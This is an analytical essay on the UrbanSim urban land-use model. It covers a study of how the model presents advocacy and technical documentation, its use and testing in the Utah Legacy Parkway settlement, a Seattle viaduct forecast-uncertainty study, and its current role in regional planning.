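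The counting rule exaggerates the rise. A participant had to approve of three things at the bottom level, two in the middle and only one at the top. If people had tossed a coin for each item, 12.5% would have approved of all three perspectives, 25% of both middle components and 50% of the whole system, even though nobody preferred any item to another. Real answers are not independent in this way, so the distortion is probably smaller, but it still makes the rise look larger than it is.

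The separate figures still favour the whole system. As the only information, 55% would have accepted the whole system, compared with 25% for the perspectives framework, 20% for the documentation and between 15% and 30% for an individual perspective. Whether these gaps are statistically significant depends on how many people changed their answer in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals. The best case for the researchers is that everyone who accepted a part also accepted the whole. In that case, p is 0.016 for the whole system against the documentation, 0.03 against the framework and 0.06 against King County's perspective alone. On unfair discrimination, p is 0.125 against either the framework or the documentation, even in the best case.

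The comparison with the documentation alone is the most useful because it helps show what happens when a technical site includes advocates' views. With the advocacy added, acceptance rose from four people to eleven. Ratings for coherence fell slightly, from 90% to 85%, while those for democratic usefulness rose from 70% to 89%. These results give no sign that the advocacy did harm, such as by making the model look partisan.

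It is less clear that the separation caused the increase. The designers hypothesized that advocacy would be harmless if they marked it off clearly from technical description, but no participant saw a version that mixed the two. Participants had also seen both parts before they were asked to imagine having only one, so they knew what they would be losing. Some of the increase may reflect a preference for more information over less.

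### Facts that help one side argue

The researchers had expected people to see the Technical Documentation as largely separate from advocacy, but 12 of 17 people (71%) called it useful for advocating certain views. This does not show that a majority of residents would agree (p = 0.14), but it suggests that more than a few would.

One participant praised the documentation for having no bias, and another said that "you have to have facts to advocate for a viewpoint", so the finding does not mean that participants thought the documentation was biased. A neutrally worded page can still help one side more than the other. One participant described how a developer and the neighbours opposing a new building could each "fact pick" to support their case. They can pick only from the facts available, and neutral wording could not make up for the environmental indicators that UrbanSim had lacked.

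Definitions can also favour a side. Chris Davis, in *A Synthesis of Data and Methods across Scales*, a chapter on the Cascadia Scorecard, observes that whether a region sprawls depends heavily on the extent, scale and resolution of the analysis. For example, two adjoining areas of 100 acres might have 2,000 and 200 residents, and an area might count as compact if it has at least 12 people per acre. Measured separately, the areas have 20 and 2 people per acre, so 91% of the residents live in a compact area. Measured together, they have 11 people per acre, so none of the residents do. Someone campaigning against sprawl and someone defending the region's record could therefore choose different scales and reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetical mistake.

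*The minority report*, a commentary on urban indicators, argues more generally that indicators never offer a neutral view of reality, because nobody has a "god's eye view". This is true, but the voters' pamphlet pattern is still useful because it lets readers know that the realtors wrote one page to persuade them and the modellers wrote another to explain a calculation. Readers would be wrong to infer that only the realtors' page contains value judgements.

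Friedman and colleagues note that King County's perspective covered many of the same issues as Northwest Environment Watch's and favored similar outcomes, but presented them as adopted government policy. Of those who gave a rating, 70% called the county's page useful for advocacy and 90% called it useful for democracy, compared with 89% and 68% for the environmental group's page. The sample is too small to establish the difference, but official status could plausibly make a contested goal look less like an opinion. The county can reasonably reply that its goals came from an elected council, which gives them a standing that a campaign group's goals lack, but a realtor may still want to change them.

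### Whether the method made a difference

Friedman and colleagues accept that thoughtful designers might sometimes produce much the same system without value sensitive design. For UrbanSim, though, they believe the method drew their attention to indirect stakeholders and to legitimacy, and made them spell out how they set priorities. They also argue that in a field as contentious as urban planning, the design process matters as much as the result, because it lets designers answer anyone who accuses them of favouring their own values.

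The first part is plausible but rests on the designers' own account. No second team tried the same task with ordinary methods, and the central idea came from a pamphlet that value sensitive design had not influenced. The method's influence is easier to see in the rule about wheelchair access, since a team that simply responded to demand would have had little reason to protect a small group from the majority. The argument about process is good, but it needs different evidence. The 20 residents judged the finished pages, and nobody asked them whether the team had chosen its partners fairly or whether they minded that researchers had drafted the perspectives.

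The participants were also an unusual group. All had at least some college education, half had a postgraduate degree, and their ages ranged from 19 to 63. Friedman and colleagues describe them as mainly educated and middle-class, and say that later work should include young people, older people and the underprivileged. They also admit that three organizations cannot cover the full range of concerns. To fill the gaps, the team might have to find groups with no published position and help them write one, which would take far more staff time than adapting existing material.

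As a first step towards hearing from individuals, the researchers asked participants to try a mock commenting tool by sticking photographs and notes to the computer screen. One participant put a picture of a person sleeping on the pavement beside a note about considering the "underclassed". Reactions ranged from neutral to strongly favourable, but the study still did not include the residents described in that note.

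No public decision depended on the system when the participants rated it. The team saw testing early as an advantage because it could still change the design. In 2008 the team expected UrbanSim to enter public debate significantly within a year. Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2009) repeated in a journal article that the team had evidence of success for all three of its goals: bringing new stakeholders into direct use of the system, letting them guide its development, and allowing advocacy while strengthening legitimacy. The evidence for the third goal came from people with no road or zoning change at stake. Someone whose house lies in the path of a motorway may be much less willing to accept a page that explains, however fairly, why others want the road built.

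## UrbanSim in real disputes over roads

UrbanSim was involved in a dispute over a road before its designers built the Indicator Browser or the Indicator Perspectives. In 1996 Mike Leavitt, the governor of Utah, proposed the Legacy Highway, which would run more than 100 miles and pass Salt Lake City. The court fight was over the Legacy Parkway, a four-lane road running 14 miles north from near the city. Officials expected travel in the surrounding counties to grow by 69% by 2020, and planned the parkway together with a wider interstate and more public transport. Building the parkway would mean filling 114 acres of wetland.

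### The Utah lawsuits and the settlement

In January 2001, after federal agencies approved the parkway, the campaign group Utahns for Better Transportation and the mayor of Salt Lake City sued over the wetland permit and the environmental review. The Sierra Club, a national environmental group, filed a second suit that added claims under the Clean Air Act. That law bars federal agencies from approving a region's transport plans unless the forecast emissions fit the state's plan for clean air.

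Those forecasts depend on where people will live. In *UrbanSim*, an article for the Seattle Daily Journal of Commerce, Waddell (2002) reported that environmentalists feared the cycle of sprawl and traffic described in the ring motorway example. The regional planning agency, the Wasatch Front Regional Council (WFRC), had no way to test this. It forecast growth with a spreadsheet that extended past trends, then adjusted the results with advice from experts and cities. *UrbanSim* (Waddell, Franklin and Britting, 2003), an assessment of the model for the region, reports that this forecast included no feedback from transport to land use. The agency would therefore forecast the same homes in the same places with or without the parkway, and would leave out the driving of anyone the road attracted to a new suburb.

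In June 2002 the Sierra Club, the federal agencies and the state settled the Clean Air Act claims. The Federal Highway Administration would provide $50,000 to prepare data for UrbanSim and document a test of it. WFRC would then use the model in its regular planning if its own board, the Federal Highway Administration and a panel of outside experts all judged it suitable. The Sierra Club would designate one of the experts, and the panel had to publish its findings. In return, the Sierra Club dropped these claims and promised not to cite inadequate land-use modelling to challenge any clean-air finding made before 31 January 2004.

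The settlement did not decide whether the state could build the parkway. Waddell wrote in 2002 that the settlement included the order to halt construction. According to the 2003 assessment, however, a federal appeals court issued that order in November 2001, in the case about the wetlands and the environmental review. The court ruled against the project in September 2002. The parkway opened in 2008.

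### How the model did in its tests

Joseph Schofer of Northwestern University chaired the review panel of five technical experts. The other members were Eric Miller of the University of Toronto, the modeller John Abraham, and Gordon Garry and Jeff Tayman from the planning agencies of Sacramento and San Diego. Two local committees also advised, one on policy and the other on the scenarios. The second included a representative of Kennecott, a mining company that owned about half the remaining developable land in Salt Lake County. Neither committee's member list included anyone from the Sierra Club.

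The panel told the modellers to stop changing the model and run it forward from 1997, so they could compare its results with recent data. The population figures below, rounded to the nearest thousand, cover the parts of the four counties in the study area.

| County | Model's starting point, 1997 | Observed, 2000 | Simulated, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake | 860,000 | 877,000 | 987,000 |
| Utah | 295,000 | 365,000 | 304,000 |
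| Davis | 193,000 | 239,000 | 211,000 |
| Weber | 170,000 | 189,000 | 194,000 |

The model put fewer people in Utah County in 2003 than lived there in 2000. Some of this error probably came from the starting data, because the county is unlikely to have grown by 24% in three years. But the model also put growth in the wrong places. Utah County received 30% of the region's population growth between 1990 and 2000, but only 5% of the simulated growth. The model made the opposite error for jobs, putting too much growth in Utah County and too little in Salt Lake County, although WFRC thought the observed job figures were unreliable.

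Waddell and colleagues traced much of the trouble to land prices. They had estimated the model's weights using observed prices, but once the simulation started, it used only simulated prices. Where the two differed, the results were unstable for the first five or six years. The modellers knew of a standard statistical remedy but had not yet applied it.

The panel also asked for forecasts to 2030 that changed one thing at a time. The modellers removed a section of the Bangerter Highway, removed a planned light rail line, doubled the cost of parking in Salt Lake City and drew an urban growth boundary. They also ran a scenario with no new transport projects. The effects mostly went in the expected direction, and the largest came from the growth boundary and from building nothing. These tests could show whether the model ignored roads or responded to them in absurd ways, but not whether an effect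 was the right size. Because the highway test used the Bangerter Highway, the tests gave no direct evidence about the Legacy Parkway.

Waddell and colleagues concluded that, with better inputs and some refinements, UrbanSim should be usable for baseline forecasts and for studying large projects. They thought it less suitable for small highway improvements and admitted they could not say how accurate it was. Their verdict was fairly candid, but Waddell and Franklin worked for the university that had built the model, and Britting worked for the agency that might adopt it. Their document does not include the panel's final judgement. The panel had little time to reach one. The settlement required the review to finish by the end of 2003, and the main forecast dates from 19 December and the document from 26 December.

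*Integrated Modeling for Regional Transport Planning* (Li, Hacker and colleagues, 2008) describes how WFRC went on to apply the model in Wasatch Choices 2040, a regional planning exercise. According to WFRC's *Models and Forecasting*, the agency still predicts development with a model that runs on the UrbanSim platform. In 2019 three land-use modellers from agencies in Albuquerque, Detroit and Phoenix reviewed that model and found it well within best practice.

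### Why the parties accepted it

The tools for explaining UrbanSim played no part in its acceptance in Utah, because the parties settled before those tools existed. The modellers also ran most of the tests with scripts instead of the ordinary user interface. UrbanSim's basic design did matter, because it represented the effect of roads on development, which gave the Sierra Club a reason to want the model. A model without that effect would have been no use to the club, however well documented it was.

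The agreement brought UrbanSim into the agency for testing. Both sides could accept this without believing the model was right, as long as they preferred testing it to continuing the lawsuit. The outside review made it safer to agree, because the Sierra Club could choose one of the experts and WFRC's board could still refuse the model. The agreement also let outsiders request the documentation needed to run the region's travel model, though they might have to buy the software. This gave opponents a right to inspect part of the forecast even if the modellers didn't want to cooperate.

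These obligations expired on 31 January 2004, about five weeks after the assessment. WFRC's use of the model in later years is therefore evidence that its planners found it worthwhile. It is much weaker evidence that the public accepted it, since a planning agency can adopt a model that most residents have never heard of.

### Seattle's Alaskan Way Viaduct

Researchers used UrbanSim in Seattle to study how much anyone could know about a road's benefits. In 2001 an earthquake damaged the Alaskan Way Viaduct, an elevated highway on the city's waterfront that carried about 110,000 cars a day. By 2008 officials had narrowed the possible replacements to another elevated road, a tunnel, or better surface streets and public transport. Critics of the surface option feared traffic jams, and the state's forecasts supported them. A newspaper reported that an elevated road would save drivers on three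 routes 10, 13 and 10 minutes compared with the surface option.

Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell (2011), in *Uncertain benefits*, objected that such single figures conceal how uncertain the forecasts are. They used Bayesian melding, a method that combines many runs of a model with observed data to produce a range of likely outcomes. In its standard form it works as follows:

1. The modellers describe each uncertain input by a probability distribution, and draw many sets of inputs from these distributions.
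2. They run the model with each set from a past year to a more recent year for which they have data.
3. They give each run a weight proportional to the probability of the observed data given that run's results, so runs that fit better count for more.
4. They continue the runs into the future and combine the forecasts using the weights. They also shift and widen the result to allow for the model's typical errors.

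Suppose a district had 1,000 households in a recent year, and three runs of the model had predicted 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the weights are proportional to 1, exp(−0.5) and exp(−2), which gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. If the same runs predict future commutes of 20, 25 and 30 minutes, the weighted average is 22.5 minutes, compared with an unweighted average of 25. These numbers are invented, and a real application would compare the runs with data from hundreds of zones.

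The allowance for error in the last step is essential. In an earlier test on Eugene, Oregon, the same three researchers found that repeating the simulation and reporting how much the results varied understated the uncertainty. The results vary because UrbanSim makes random draws, but every run shares the model's faults, so the results can be very similar and all be wrong.

### The viaduct study and its results

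The Seattle simulation started from data for 2000. In one scenario, a road of equal capacity replaced the viaduct. In the other, the viaduct was removed in 2010, with no street improvements or added buses to compensate. The researchers compared average morning commutes in 2020 on 22 routes. Unlike the state's study, the simulation allowed households and businesses to move and workers to change jobs in the meantime.

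The travel model took about 16 hours to calculate one year, so the team could not run it hundreds of times. For each scenario they used only four sets of inputs and generated five land-use patterns from each. UrbanSim's results hardly changed with the inputs, so they gave the runs equal weight and left out the weighting that distinguishes the standard method. They used observed data to correct for error instead. They compared the simulated households and jobs for 2005 with the real figures, and did the same for travel times on 14 trips. The travel model's times were about twice the real ones, so the team roughly halved all its forecasts and added a margin of error.

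Ševčíková and colleagues found no sign that removing the viaduct would lengthen commutes on the 14 routes that did not use it. On the eight that did, the median increase ranged from 1.5 to 9.2 minutes and averaged 6.1. The 95% interval for each of these eight routes included zero. The researchers plotted the intervals without listing their endpoints, but according to a University of Washington news release, increases of more than 20 minutes were also reasonable projections in a few cases.

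The researchers concluded that people might be expecting more benefit from keeping the viaduct's capacity than the evidence could support. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presented a 10-minute saving as fact. But an interval that includes zero does not show that the effect is zero, and all eight medians pointed to longer journeys. Although the eight routes overlap and so are not independent evidence, a driver on the viaduct still had good reason to expect some delay.

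The intervals may also have been too wide for comparing the two scenarios. If the travel model is 10% too slow on a route, it will probably be too slow with or without the viaduct, and most of the error will cancel out when the two times are subtracted. Ševčíková and colleagues do not describe matching the travel-time errors between scenarios. If the errors on two 30-minute trips were independent, the margin they used would give a 95% interval of about 12 minutes either side of the estimated difference, too wide to distinguish a real six-minute delay from no delay.

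Two other limits affect the results in opposite directions. The regional travel model did not include the traffic signals and crossings of downtown streets, so it may have underestimated congestion there. However, the scenario without the viaduct was harsher than the real surface option, which included improvements to streets and public transport.

### Whether the study affected the decision

In January 2009 the governor, the mayor and the county executive agreed on a tunnel. The researchers ran their simulations late that year. Raftery told the University of Washington that they had thought the issue was settled but still "of academic interest". The debate then revived under a new mayor who opposed the tunnel, and in 2011 the city's transport department cited the study in a report on the tunnel's effects. There is no sign that the study changed the outcome. The state built the tunnel, which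 opened in 2019.

An honest range would still have been useful to voters. A single figure lets residents consider only whether ten minutes is worth the cost, while a range also lets them consider how bad the traffic might get and how likely several billion dollars would be to buy very little. A range also makes the model more transparent in a way that open code does not, because someone can read every line of a program without learning how far off its forecasts usually are.

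But the range covered only travel time, so it didn't help residents who cared more about greenhouse gas emissions or access to the waterfront. Even people who accepted the whole distribution could disagree about the road, and Raftery acknowledged that some might think six minutes worth almost any price. The designers had made the Indicator Perspectives for this kind of disagreement, but the study reported travel times without commentary from opposing groups.

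### UrbanSim in regional planning today

The agencies around Seattle and Salt Lake City were already using UrbanSim operationally in 2009 and have continued to use it in their planning. The Puget Sound Regional Council (PSRC), which plans for the Seattle region, began adapting it with Waddell's group in 2003. According to PSRC's *2012 Land Use Forecast* (2012), the agency used UrbanSim to analyse the options for its Transportation 2040 plan. When its agreement with the university ended in 2009, PSRC arranged for the company Urban Analytics to maintain the software.

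PSRC uses UrbanSim for a narrower job in its more recent official forecast. Its *Land Use Vision* (2023) describes running the model in "allocation mode". Staff first set totals for each city, or part of a city, from growth targets that the counties have adopted. UrbanSim then distributes that growth within each area. If a city's target is 10,000 new households and its zoning leaves room for only 8,000, the model relaxes the zoning limit until all 10,000 fit. Staff also set the totals so that 65% of population growth and 75% of job growth would go to regional centres and places near frequent public transport, as regional policy intends.

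In this mode a new motorway can change where people live within a city, but it cannot draw them from one city to another, because each city's total is fixed in advance. This removes much of the effect that the Sierra Club wanted planners to examine. PSRC has a good reason to fix the totals, since cities need consistent figures when they plan how to carry out agreed policies. But a resident who sees most of the new homes beside railway stations could easily take the map as evidence that the policy will work, even though the modellers assumed its success when they produced the map.

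PSRC warns readers that the forecast is only one possible distribution of growth, and tells them to adjust the figures where they have better local knowledge and document the changes. The list of limitations in UrbanSim's Technical Documentation is similar in spirit. PSRC can also use the model more freely. Its *UrbanSim (Parcel-Based Land Use Model)* describes scenarios in which planners change land-use plans or highway projects to see what might happen. In Utah, WFRC's totals are for whole counties, which gives its model more room to move growth between cities.

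Equity is harder to forecast than the number of homes. PSRC's undated presentation *Regional Transportation Plan Analysis Tools* states that the agency does not forecast race or disability. It instead uses "Equity Focus Areas", which relate future changes to where people live today. This can show whether a neighbourhood with many disabled residents would get better bus service, but not whether those residents would still live there. If a new railway line raised rents and pushed out poorer households, the area could score well on access to transport even though the people the measure was meant to help had moved somewhere worse.

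Elected officials mostly decide what the agency measures. For PSRC's *Regional Transportation Plan* (2026), its boards chose six priorities: maintenance, climate, safety, equity, accessibility and finance. They and their advisory committees then compared four scenarios on cost and performance. Almost 700 people took part in the public outreach, or about one in 6,400 of the region's residents. Some commenters on the draft asked for better performance measurement, and the boards added this to the agency's future work.

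Outside groups therefore have about as much power as UrbanSim's three partner organizations had over new indicators. But voters can remove PSRC's board members, unlike UrbanSim's designers, whom nobody had elected.
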